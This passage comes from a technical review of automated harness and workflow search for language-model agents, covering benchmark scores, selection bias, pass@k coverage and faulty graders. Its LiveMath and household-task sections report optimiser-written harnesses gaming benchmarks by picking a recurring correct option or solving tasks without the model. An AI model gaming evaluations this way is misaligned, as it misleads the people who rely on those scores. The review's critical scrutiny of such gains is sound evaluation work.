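The models had no tools, and the checking program graded only final answers, so any checking inside a workflow was meant to come from another model call. In one printed example, three workers draft a Sudoku solution, an aggregator combines the drafts, and a last call validates the result against the original puzzle. But the optimiser wrote the Python code that connects the calls, and it could have put a small solver there. Ding and colleagues found a harness search that did this, and Cadet and colleagues don't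 report checking for it.

### Which average is 89.1%?

Cadet and colleagues highlight three tasks on which the mean workflow score was higher than the score from one call to GPT-5.4. The workflows scored 89.1% against 10.0% on a navigation puzzle described in words, 35.9% against 3.3% on magic squares, and 84.9% against 46.7% on stack permutation, a puzzle about the order in which items can leave a stack.

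These figures are probably averages of the best workflow from each search, not of all workflows, because elsewhere the paper gives a lower average of 56.1% for the navigation workflows. The results for Slant, a puzzle that almost no workflow solved, support this reading. Its statistics imply that two of 1,136 workflows scored 5% and the rest scored zero, so the average over all workflows would be about 0.01%. Averaging the best score from each of 60 searches gives about 0.17%, which rounds to the reported 0.2%.

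The table shows both averages for nine of the puzzles.

| Puzzle | One call, GPT-5.4 | One call, mini | One call, nano | All workflows | Best of each search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 10.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 | 56.1 | 89.1 |
| Stack permutation | 46.7 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 50.8 | 84.9 |
| Magic square | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 35.9 |
| Binario | 15.0 | 21.7 | 13.3 | 20.8 | 54.9 |
| Kakurasu | 21.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 49.1 |
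| Zebra logic | 51.7 | 21.7 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 37.7 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 67.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 37.6 | 64.1 |
| Sudoku | 58.3 | 55.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 44.3 |
| Twiddle | 20.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 6.1 |

The scores for the best workflow from each search are too high, because the search chose that workflow on the same 20 puzzles that produced its score, with one run per workflow. Reporting the best workflow is still reasonable, since it is the one a user of AFlow would get. Much of the gain on stack permutation could come from this selection, as the average over all workflows on that task is only 4 points above one call to GPT-5.4.

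On seven of the 26 puzzles, even the winning workflows scored lower on average than a single call to GPT-5.4. Four of the seven are in the table (zebra logic, tic-tac-toe, Sudoku and Twiddle), and the others are Campsite, Skyscraper and a second version of Sudoku. This comparison puts the workflows at a disadvantage because their workers are smaller models. The winners clearly beat a single call to either small model on tic-tac-toe and zebra logic, but they did worse than a single call to mini on Sudoku.

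### A single call without reasoning

The single calls to GPT-5.4 probably ran without reasoning. Cadet and colleagues don't state the reasoning effort, but they set the temperature to 0 for all the models in their workflows. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning effort is "none", which is the default.

A model that thinks before answering can try a solution, find a conflict and start again within one call. A workflow of up to 20 calls without reasoning may be an awkward way of getting the same effect. The scores are consistent with this. One call to GPT-5.4 averaged 21% over all 30 puzzles, including the sliding-tile ones, and the winning workflows averaged 30%. In *Enigmata*, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, scored 65.1% at high effort. That test used other puzzle instances and six more puzzle types, but the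 gap is too large for those differences to explain easily.

The puzzle results show that a search can improve a small model's performance with reasoning off. The study has no self-consistency baseline and no baseline with the same number of calls, so it doesn't show that the arrangement of calls helped more than extra computation would have.

### Checkers that reject right answers

The two largest gains relative to one call, on navigation and magic squares, also involve faulty puzzles. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) examined the *Enigmata* code before using it for training and found that the navigation checker accepted only one stored solution, although others were valid. The magic-square checker rejected negative numbers, and therefore 48.8% of its own reference answers, and the prompt omitted the rule that all entries must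 differ.

Cadet and colleagues do not report correcting these faults. A model answering once has no information about which valid route the checker accepts, or that repeated numbers will lose the point. AFlow's optimiser can infer these rules from its logs and add them to the prompts. The perfect-scoring navigation workflow was also the second cheapest of the 26 top workflows, as one would expect if better instructions accounted for most of the gain. The gain on the benchmark would still be real, but it would be very little evidence about how to arrange calls.

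The faults also affect the puzzles with no gain. Single calls solved no Slant, Light Up or Minesweeper puzzles, and the winning workflows averaged 0.2%, 0.4% and 4.3% on them. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues rewrote the prompts for all three because the stated rules did not match the checker. On Light Up the checker accepted only one stored solution, and on Minesweeper it often rejected answers that correctly identified more mines than the reference did. The near-zero scores on these puzzles are therefore poor evidence that workflows can't help.

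### Design rules from discarded workflows

Cadet and colleagues kept all the failures, so they could compare workflows that have a feature with workflows that lack it. A language model repeatedly edited a script that extracted features from each workflow's code and prompts and used them to predict the workflow's score. After 300 such trials, they tested the most promising features on searches they had held back. They used only the 13 puzzles on which the features predicted scores reasonably well.

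| Feature of the workflow | Median effect, training searches | Median effect, held-back searches | Held-back puzzles with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with Star | −3.6 | −4.5 | 4 of 12 |
| Uses SharedMemory | +7.2 | +13.5 | 6 of 10 |
| Longer prompts than the median | +7.3 | +11.8 | 6 of 13 |
| More placeholders than the median | +10.2 | +5.9 | 7 of 13 |

Placeholders are slots in a prompt that the code fills with the puzzle or another call's output. Using features of the code alone, the script could predict 52% of the variation in scores. Adding features of the prompts raised this to 64%.

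The SharedMemory effect repeated almost exactly in the held-back searches. It looks larger there only because three puzzles dropped out for lack of data. On the ten puzzles that remain, the median effect in the training searches was 13.8 points, which nearly matches the held-back median. The held-back searches used the same 20 puzzle instances as the training searches, so the rules are untested on new ones.

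Each of the rules has another plausible explanation. Workflows with SharedMemory cost about twice as much to run as those without it, $0.25 against $0.12 for 20 puzzles, and Cadet and colleagues did not compare them at equal cost. Star is at a disadvantage at a temperature of 0 because its workers differ only in their prompts. The optimiser's usage example gives all three workers the same prompt, so they would return nearly identical answers. Prompts may get longer as a search goes on, and later workflows also score higher because they descend from good parents. Cadet and colleagues hid the round number from the script, which doesn't remove this link, and they do not claim that length itself raises scores.

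### What the favourable tasks share

Each SMFR problem divides into independent parts, one per investor. The division is the same in every problem, so a person can work it out once and write it into code. The multi-hop questions that Tran and Kiela used also have several steps, but a model has to work out a different split for each question, and a single agent usually did better on these questions with an equal budget.

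Each step in SMFR also needs only a small part of the input. For example, the call that calculates George's price limit does not need Coca-Cola's share price. It is less clear that length itself was a problem for a single call. The audit describes a haystack of more than 50,000 tokens, but its own statistics give an average of about 4,300 per problem. That estimate is based on word counts, so it is too low for tables of numbers, though probably not by a factor of ten. GPT-5 can easily read an input of that size, but it is harder for it to do the whole calculation up to six times without a mistake.

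The steps in SMFR have definite intermediate results, such as a price or a date, so a designer can test each step separately and repair the weak ones. In puzzles, a workflow can check the final result, for instance by adding up the rows of a magic square, but this seems to help only if the checker is good enough. A Sudoku grid is just as easy to check, yet the winning workflows on Sudoku scored 44.3%, below the 55.0% of a single call to GPT-5.4 mini. Their checkers were small models, probably with reasoning off, although a few lines of Python could have checked the grid without error.

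## Meta-Harness: more reliable success or more tasks within reach

AFlow and MaAS search over workflows, but a search can also rewrite the code of an agent's whole harness. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of this search to a coding agent, a language model that can run terminal commands and edit files. The coding agent is Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6.

Every harness tested so far has a folder with its source code, its scores and its execution traces, which record the prompts, tool calls and model outputs. Each round has three steps:

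1. The agent searches these folders with ordinary terminal commands, reads the files that look relevant and tries to work out why earlier harnesses failed.
2. It writes new harnesses, each a single Python file, and a quick test rejects any that don't run.
3. Separate code runs the new harnesses on the search tasks and saves the results in new folders.

A typical Meta-Harness search tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. The agent decides which design to modify next, whereas AFlow uses a formula.

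The agent can also read far more than AFlow's optimiser can. Testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, and in a search on terminal tasks the agent read a median of 82 files per round, about half code and half traces. The traces seem to matter a lot. On text classification, the median candidate scored 50.0% on the search questions when the agent could read the traces. The median was 34.6% when the agent had only code and scores, and 34.9% when it also had summaries of the traces.

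### Gains on classification and terminal tasks

Lee and colleagues first searched for a harness that helps GPT-OSS-120B classify text. In LawBench, the model must name the criminal charges that fit a case description. In Symptom2Disease it must give a diagnosis, and in USPTO it must identify which chemicals react to form a given molecule. The harness receives labelled examples and controls what the model is shown. ACE, the strongest hand-designed baseline on average, builds up written notes from experience.

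| Harness | Average | LawBench | Symptom2Disease | USPTO | Added context (thousands of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 48.6 | 45.0 | 86.8 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| ACE | 40.9 | 29.0 | 77.8 | 16.0 | 50.8 |
| All examples in the prompt | 40.8 | 29.0 | 78.3 | 15.0 | 12.3 |
| No examples | 27.4 | 7.0 | 63.2 | 12.0 | 0 |

LawBench accounts for about two thirds of the 7.7-point lead over ACE. The winning harness calls the model once. Its prompt lists the valid labels, shows one relevant example of each, and then places similar cases with different labels side by side. Some of the gain probably comes from showing the model the exact label names the grader accepts.

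The second main result is on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 terminal tasks. The search began from two published harnesses. One of them, Terminus-KIRA, scores 74.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 33.7% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The harness the search produced scored 76.4% with Opus and 37.6% with Haiku. One hand-built harness is listed at 81.8% with Opus, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from the published code.

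These gains amount to 1.5 and 3.5 tasks, and the search used the same 89 tasks that produced the final scores. Lee and colleagues argue that splitting such a small benchmark would leave too few tasks to search on. They checked the winning code for text copied from particular tasks, but that check can't detect a harness that scored well by luck. Zeng and colleagues calculated that confirming a 3.4-point difference on Terminal-Bench takes about 23 searches per method, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports no average gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when the search tasks and test tasks are separate.

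In one logged search, the starting harness scored 64.4%, and the agent's first two candidates scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The agent blamed a prompt in both candidates that told the model to clean up its files, which apparently led it to delete things it still needed. After four more failures, the agent stopped changing the control loop and reached its best design by adding a single command that runs before the model's first turn. The command lists the working folder, installed programming languages, package managers and free memory, which saves the model two to four turns of looking around. The harness gained most on tasks that need unusual software.

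The scores in this log are all consistent with 90 runs per candidate, so the first two drops amount to five and six runs. Random variation could easily produce drops of that size. The agent also had the traces, so its diagnosis may still be right, but the scores alone are weak evidence for it.

### Coverage from repeated attempts

All of these scores are pass@1, so we can't tell from them whether the software snapshot made success more frequent (elicitation) or brought new tasks within reach (expansion). Kim and colleagues ran their own Meta-Harness searches, with Claude Opus 5 as the optimiser, and ran each finished system 64 or 128 times on every test task.

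Suppose a system solves a task in c of n attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate its pass@k on that task, for k up to n, as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

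For example, suppose two of five attempts succeed. Of the C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of attempts, C(3, 2) = 3 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 70%. A simpler estimate uses the observed success rate of 40% to get 1 − 0.6² = 64%, but this method is too low on average. For a system whose true success rate is 40%, the true pass@2 is 64%, while the simple estimate from five attempts averages 59.2%.

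Each comparison in the study includes the model with the optimised harness, the same model with the starting harness, and a stronger reference that also uses the starting harness. The reference shows what someone could get by paying for a larger model, or for more reasoning, instead of a search.

| Tasks | Model in the search | Stronger reference | Test tasks | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
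| Text classification | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 412 | 64 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 300 | 128 |
| AppWorld | GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 168 | 128 |

In AppWorld, an agent writes Python code to operate simulated applications. The text classification tasks are the same three that Lee and colleagues used.

### LawBench: 49 tasks kept, 7 added

On LawBench, the smaller model with the optimised harness beat the larger one by 16 points with one attempt. The larger model caught up with 11 attempts and led by 4 points with 64 attempts.

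| System | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, starting harness | 18.9 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, optimised harness | 44.0 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, starting harness | 28.0 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, optimised harness | 38.7 | 59 |

GPT-OSS-20B with the starting harness solved 53 of the 100 test tasks at least once in 64 attempts. With the optimised harness it solved 49 of those and 7 others. The optimised harness raised the single-attempt success rate by 25.1 points, and 21.0 of those points came from the 49 tasks solved with both harnesses. The average success rate on these 49 tasks rose from 37% to 80%, which is elicitation by Kim and colleagues' definition.

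The 7 newly solved tasks contributed 4.6 points, so the model solved them about 66% of the time on average. If the starting harness had given the model even a 5% chance on one of them, 64 straight failures would have happened less than 4% of the time. The optimised harness therefore brought a few tasks within reach.

On USPTO, coverage rose from 28 tasks to 32, but this is much weaker evidence. The 7 new tasks had only about 12 successes in 448 attempts, and the 3 lost tasks had about 3 successes in total under the starting harness. Tasks with success rates this close to zero can switch between solved and unsolved by chance. On Symptom2Disease, the optimised harness raised pass@1 by 2.6 points but solved two fewer tasks overall.

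The text classification results also depend on how much the attempts differ. Kim and colleagues ran these models at temperature 0, so most of the variety comes from the examples in the prompt. The starting harness draws new examples for each attempt, and the optimised one rebuilds its memory of examples for each repetition. When they kept that memory fixed, the optimised harness scored almost the same with one attempt (43.5%), but its LawBench coverage fell to 53, the same as the starting harness.

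A higher temperature might have changed the comparison at 64 attempts. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a small code model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A system that gives consistent answers does well at one attempt but gains little from the next 63, so part of the larger model's lead at 64 attempts may come from giving more varied answers rather than knowing more law.

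### A second search query for *Blow Out*

In text classification, the harness works with a fixed input. On HotpotQA, it also decides which passages the model reads. One question depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The starting harness runs one search, then a second that only restates the question. In 128 attempts, it never retrieved the page about the producer, George Litto, and the model responded that the passages did not mention the producer.

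The optimised harness uses its second search to look up the name that the first search found. It found the right page in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122. Both harnesses could make only two searches and four model calls, so the gain comes entirely from a better query. For this question, optimising the harness did expand what the system could do, although the model probably needed no new skill to read the answer off the page.

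Raising the limits on searches and model calls did not expand coverage further. In a separate set of three optimisation runs, Kim and colleagues increased the maximum from two searches and four model calls to twelve of each, and allowed more passages per search. Mean coverage at 128 attempts was 87.2%, against 87.8% under the tighter limits.

The larger model did not always cover more questions at large k. GPT-OSS-20B with an optimised harness covered 89.0% of the HotpotQA questions in 128 attempts, while GPT-OSS-120B with the starting harness covered 85.3%. Both optimised harnesses for Qwen3-8B beat Qwen3-32B at one attempt, and one still did at 128. The LawBench reversal is therefore common in the study but not universal, and the exceptions come from a task where the harness can fetch information.

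### The hard questions

On the questions that HotpotQA labels hard, the optimised harnesses for Qwen3-8B improved pass@1 but covered (solved at least once in 128 attempts) only 70.7% to 73.2%, compared with 70.7% for the starting harness and 78.0% for Qwen3-32B. Kim and colleagues tested all 40 candidates from one search, and every one covered fewer hard questions than the 32B model at every number of attempts. Some rejected candidates covered more hard questions than the winner, because the search chose the winner by validation accuracy, not coverage.

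Repeating the search with a larger share of hard questions raised Pass@1 on the hard test questions from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the 32B model's 59.5%. Coverage stayed at 73.2%, so the gain came from more frequent success on the same number of questions.

These percentages are consistent with a hard subset of 41 questions, of which the starting harness solved 29, the better optimised harness 30 and the 32B model 32. The agreement among the 40 candidates is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them face the same 41 questions and the same 32B result. If those questions happen to suit the 32B model, all 40 candidates will score below it. The finding needs to be tested on a larger set of hard questions.

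The results on AppWorld are more favourable. On its hard tasks, the starting harness covered 82.5%, the optimised harnesses 88.9% to 92.1%, and the high-effort reference 92.1%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 63 tasks, which would mean the optimised harnesses solved four to six more than the starting harness. As Kim and colleagues stress, no optimised harness beat the reference on hard tasks, but the best result matched it without the extra reasoning effort. That is a substantial gain in coverage as well as reliability.

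On all three benchmarks, the average gain over the starting harness across three full searches was smaller at the largest number of attempts than at one attempt. This is partly because once the starting harness has solved most tasks at least once, fewer are left for a new harness to add.

### Reading the harness to explain its failures

Kim and colleagues next took the harness optimised on the three classification datasets and ran it on three others, giving it labelled examples from each. The task in FiNER is to identify the type of a number in a financial filing, in GoEmotions the emotion in a Reddit comment, and in Banking77 the purpose of a bank customer's message. At 64 attempts, the optimised harness's coverage was 6.0, 8.0 and 11.3 points below the starting harness's, respectively. The optimised harness was slightly ahead on FiNER and GoEmotions at one attempt, but its lead was gone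 by the second.

Lee and colleagues had reported that their own harness transferred successfully to nine new datasets, averaging 73.1%, compared with 69.6% for the best simple example prompt. They measured only pass@1. On the three datasets that both studies used, their harness led the best simple prompt by 4.0 points on FiNER and 2.0 on GoEmotions, and trailed it by 3.3 on Banking77. The two studies' pass@1 results agree fairly well, although the harnesses and models differ.

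A harness is a program, so a person can read it to find out why it fails. The one from Kim and colleagues' search chooses a prompt by two properties of the labels in the examples:

- If the labels average more than 40 characters, it uses a prompt suited to long answers such as chemical formulas.
- If there are at least 30 different labels and they are shorter than that, it uses a prompt that lists the labels and allows several answers separated by semicolons.
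- Otherwise, it uses a plain classification prompt.

The second rule suits LawBench, where one case can involve several charges. Banking77 has 77 short labels, so it gets the same prompt, but each message has exactly one right label. For the message "I need a new card and I live in the United States", the model gave two labels, one for ordering a card and one for country support. Only the country support label was correct, so the grader rejected the whole answer.

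This can explain only one of the results on the new datasets, although Kim and colleagues say it explains them all. Their figures for random guessing imply 12 labels in FiNER and 28 in GoEmotions, both below the threshold of 30 for the semicolon prompt. The cause of the drops on these two datasets is unknown, but less variety between attempts is plausible, since the drops appear only from the second attempt on.

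Ding and colleagues instead read harness code to explain success. Some questions in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research mathematics, include an option stating that one of the others is true but that a stronger result can be proved. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and 53 of the 124 test questions, and it was correct every time. A Meta-Harness search for a very small model (0.8 billion parameters) produced code that looks for this option and selects it without calling the model. The system scored 100% on the 53 test questions with the option and 31% on the other 71. The instructions produced by two other search methods included the same trick.

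Pass@k would count this as expansion, because the system always solves questions that the model could not solve. The program from the same study that solves household tasks without a model is an even clearer case, because the 0.8-billion-parameter model had solved none of the 50 search tasks with the starting harness. The program also solved 93.3% of the held-out tasks, which follow the same rules. Ding and colleagues suspect that the optimiser, Claude Opus 4.8, already knew this benchmark and wrote its knowledge into the code. Readers have to check the code to see whether the model contributes, because coverage shows only that the system can solve new tasks.

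### Graders that put the larger model last

HotpotQA's usual exact-match rule accepts a reply only if it equals the reference answer. Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B under this rule with one attempt. Kim and colleagues read the larger model's replies and found that many were correct but written as full sentences. When asked which of two bands formed first, it replied "Marcy Playground was formed first" and scored zero because the reference was just "Marcy Playground".

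They replaced the rule with one that accepts a reply if it contains the reference answer and a language model judges it correct. The 32B model then scored higher. AppWorld had a similar problem. Its checker failed attempts that completed the task correctly but also returned an unrequested answer, which put GPT-OSS-120B below GPT-OSS-20B. Accepting these attempts reversed the order.

The individual replies are enough to justify changing the grader here. A ranking that looks wrong would be a questionable reason, since a researcher could keep adjusting the rules until the expected model wins. The errors also leave room for the kind of formatting gain that AFlow found on HotpotQA. Under pass@k, such a gain could look like elicitation or expansion, depending on whether the model ever gave a short answer before.

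In the main HotpotQA and AppWorld searches, Kim and colleagues chose harnesses with the original graders and applied the corrected ones only afterwards, so they repeated the searches with the corrected graders throughout. The gains over the starting harness again shrank as the number of attempts grew, and the optimised harnesses they show stayed below the stronger reference on hard tasks.

### What counting attempts can't settle

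Solving a task in at least one of many attempts helps a user only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex, an early code model, on HumanEval. One sample solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the unit tests on 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, without using the tests, solved only 44.5%.

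LawBench has no unit tests, and a user can't be sure which charges are right without already knowing them. A user who wants one answer is therefore better off with the small model and the optimised harness, which is right 44% of the time, than with the larger model and the starting harness, which is right 28% of the time. The larger model solves more tasks at least once in 64 attempts, but this coverage matters more in training, where the correct label is known and a rare success provides a worked solution to learn from. Kim and colleagues have this use in mind, along with searches that build on earlier successes.

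Guessing also inflates coverage, and the effect grows with k. If a task has L equally likely labels, k random guesses include the right one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/L)^k. Symptom2Disease has 22 labels, so 64 random guesses would cover about 95% of its tasks. The starting and optimised harnesses covered 95.8% and 94.8%, so we can learn almost nothing about either from coverage at 64 attempts. Kim and colleagues point out that at four attempts both harnesses covered about 90%, while guessing would cover 17%. On GoEmotions, 64 random guesses would cover 90% of tasks. That is probably more than either harness covered in 64 attempts, since they had covered only 61% and 56% after eight.

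Kim and colleagues borrowed their method from a debate over reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that untrained models overtake their trained versions in pass@k when k is large. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k also counts right answers that follow from wrong reasoning. Both groups partly address guessing. Wen and colleagues count an attempt only if a second model also judges its reasoning correct. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore seem rare on problems with free-form numerical answers, but they are a much bigger concern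 on tasks with a short list of labels.

A task with no success in 128 attempts may still be within reach. A system with a 2.3% chance of solving a task would fail 128 times in a row about 5% of the time. Much lower success rates occur in practice. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) uses public data in which Llama models attempted each problem 10,000 times. Llama-3-70B solved one GSM8K problem only 13 times, so 128 attempts at that problem would all fail about 85% of the time.

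Testing more tasks doesn't help with this. Singh and Singh prove that, when an evaluation pools its success counts across tasks, n attempts per task determine pass@k only up to k = n, apart from special cases. Beyond that, different mixtures of easy and hard tasks can produce exactly the same counts but very different pass@k. With 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in one of their four examples and by a factor of more than 2,600 in another. A curve that reaches 128 attempts can therefore be extended only by assuming something about how difficulty varies across tasks.

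The traces can sometimes show whether a gain came from more reliable success or from more tasks within reach, which the counts leave unclear. In the *Blow Out* example, the starting harness failed because its second query never retrieved the right page. More attempts with that query would hardly have helped unless the model happened to remember who the producer was.

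## Harness search with stronger models, retries and transfer

Most of the gains Kim and colleagues traced in their Meta-Harness searches came from the model more consistently solving tasks it could already solve occasionally. A stronger model solves more of those tasks every time, so a search should have less to improve.

### A search that found nothing

*Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026) ran Meta-Harness searches with three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the 89 terminal tasks with 28 repaired. Each search started from published harnesses, the better of which was Terminus 2, and tested ten new harnesses with one attempt per task.

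| Model | Terminus 2 | Best new harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 34.8 | 42.7 | +7.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 62.9 | +10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.8 | 70.8 | 0.0 |

The two weaker models solved seven and nine more tasks. With DeepSeek, the best new harness tied with Terminus 2, and the other nine harnesses scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. Miyai and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less scaffolding.

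The tie is a worse result than it looks, because the search chose and scored its winner on the same 89 tasks. If 20 of those tasks are toss-ups and all ten new harnesses are as good as the old one, the best of the ten should lead by about four points through luck. So the typical new harness probably made DeepSeek slightly worse, unless Terminus 2 had a lucky run. Luck probably also explains part of the gains on the other two models.

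Three models are too few to show a trend, and the middle one gained most. Very weak models may also gain little. In *CoTrace*, a search that changed only the harness helped a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model solve four more of 102 tasks and the 4-billion version solve one more. Repeated runs differ by about two tasks. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) also reports that less capable models are harder to optimise for.

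The benchmark and the starting harness matter too, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained a great deal in *HarnessOpt-Bench*. There, five frontier models serve as optimisers. Each edits a small harness, evaluates it a limited number of times and submits one version, which the benchmark scores on held-out tasks. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about enterprise documents, DeepSeek scored 34.1% with the starting harness and about 65.3% on average with the submitted ones. The benchmark measures gain as the share of missing points recovered, here (65.3 − 34.1) / (100 − 34.1) = 47%. But four of five off-the-shelf harnesses scored between 68.7% and 73.4% with the same model, so much of the gain came from starting with a harness weaker than existing ones.

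On two of the benchmarks, the optimisers also started from better harnesses while the model inside stayed the same. Each figure is an average over 45 searches.

| Benchmark | Score of the starting harness | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.0 | 31.0% |
| GAIA | 47.5 | 16.3% |
| GAIA | 59.6 | 2.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.0 | 30.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 24.1 | 13.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 38.0 | 1.9% |

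The searches gained only about one point when they started from the strongest harnesses, so gains can disappear even when the model stays the same. But Terminus 2 can't fully explain DeepSeek's result, because the same harness left room for improvement with Luna.

At least one paper reports a gain from search on a model that started as high as DeepSeek did. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records what worked and failed in past runs and uses similar cases to adjust the harness for each new task. With GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench, it scored 80.6%, against 72.2% for the Codex harness, but the test set had only 18 tasks, so the gain is one and a half tasks. On two other benchmarks, scores rose from 60.0% to 76.7% and from 90.0% to 96.7%, which would be five and two more tasks in sets of 30. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

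### Tree search returns

*HarnessFlow* gives better evidence on strong models because it repeats its searches with a larger model. It reuses AFlow's tree, but each node is a complete harness, and a coding agent (Codex with GPT-5.5) makes the changes. The agent can read earlier code, scores and traces, and can copy from a library of 21 modules for jobs such as keeping notes or shortening long outputs.

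Each of the 15 rounds extends one of the five best harnesses so far. The formula for choosing among them gives 65% of the weight to high validation scores and 35% to harnesses that earlier rounds have seldom extended directly. It scales score differences by the noise in the evaluation, so a harness that leads another by one standard error gets about 2.7 times its weight in the score-based part. This avoids the problem in AFlow's formula, where scores recorded as fractions hardly affect the choice.

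With GPT-5.4 mini, the searched harnesses averaged 69.5% on held-out tasks from six benchmarks, compared with 58.6% for the starting harnesses, 64.8% for Codex, and 65.5% for Meta-Harness with the same 15 attempts. The table compares results on the three benchmarks where the search also ran with the larger GPT-5.4. TAU2-bench simulates customer service, and WebShop simulates an online store.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 mini, start | GPT-5.4 mini, searched | GPT-5.4, start | GPT-5.4, searched |
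|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU2-bench | 64.0 | 81.8 | 83.8 | 88.1 |
| AppWorld | 72.0 | 80.8 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| WebShop | 47.8 | 69.5 | 56.3 | 71.7 |
| Average | 61.3 | 77.4 | 74.2 | 83.6 |

The average gain fell from 16.1 points with the small model to 9.4 with the large one, mostly because the large model had fewer points left to gain. As a share of the points still missing, the gain fell only from 42% to 36%. Averaged over these three benchmarks, the small model with a searched harness scored 3.2 points higher than the large model with the starting harness, at about a third of the cost per task. That lead comes entirely from WebShop, and the small model was about two points behind on each of the other two benchmarks.

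HarnessFlow's results seem to rest on one search per benchmark, and the reported deviations come from rerunning finished harnesses, not from repeating the search. This makes the comparison with Meta-Harness less certain than it looks, and it weakens the ablation in which mixing the two selection rules beat either rule alone by more than five points on average. HarnessFlow also has no baseline that spends the same amount of money on retries.

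### Five harnesses or five attempts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* does include that baseline. It gives four methods five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, all starting from a harness whose only tool is a command line:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement has each attempt read a summary of the previous one.
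- Harness evolution rewrites one shared harness after each round of attempts at all 89 tasks.
- Harness scaling rewrites a separate harness for each task.

In one setting, the methods have no access to the benchmark's tests, so in parallel sampling the model has to judge its own attempts. In the other, the methods get the test results and can use them to choose the final attempt. The scores are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

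| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt, while parallel sampling gained 4.1 points. This setting is more realistic because users rarely have the hidden tests.

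When tests are available, the pass@1 column overstates parallel sampling's advantage over harness evolution. Parallel sampling's 82.0 is the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, because the tests pick the successful one. Harness evolution's 69.7 is the success rate of a single attempt with the new harness, which a user could get without tests. The pass@5 column is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is three points. Nearly all of that gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, where harness evolution trailed by 9.5 points. The methods were about level on the two stronger models.

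The comparison also favors harness evolution, because the budget counts attempts at tasks but not the model calls used to study the traces and rewrite the harness. On the other hand, five harnesses is a very short search. HarnessFlow tried 15, and Meta-Harness typically tries about 60.

A separate experiment tested whether an evolved harness helps on new tasks, using 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a winner and 34 for the final test. Scores changed by +1.2 points for Opus 4.6, zero for GPT-5.4 and −1.4 for GPT-5.4 mini. The experiment rules out a large gain but not a modest one, because each of the ten validation tasks counts for ten points, and validation scores could hardly have distinguished a harness that was five points better.

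Harness search did beat refining play with a fixed harness on long games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and the score compares its number of moves with a human's. Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it kept refining its play with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 21.1 and 38.2. The agents wrote tools such as one that compares successive frames of the game. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gains were smaller, at 6.4 and 3.9 points. Each harness was used only on the game it came from, so these results don't show that harnesses generalise. Stronger models may also leave less room for improvement. VISTA's designers report that their harness, from which the ARC-AGI-3 searches started, gets perfect scores on the same 25 games with Opus 5.

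### When a search pays for itself

Suppose a search has a one-time cost F, one attempt with the old harness costs c, the alternative is n attempts per task, and the new harness costs c′ per task. The search becomes cheaper after

N = F / (n·c − c′) tasks.

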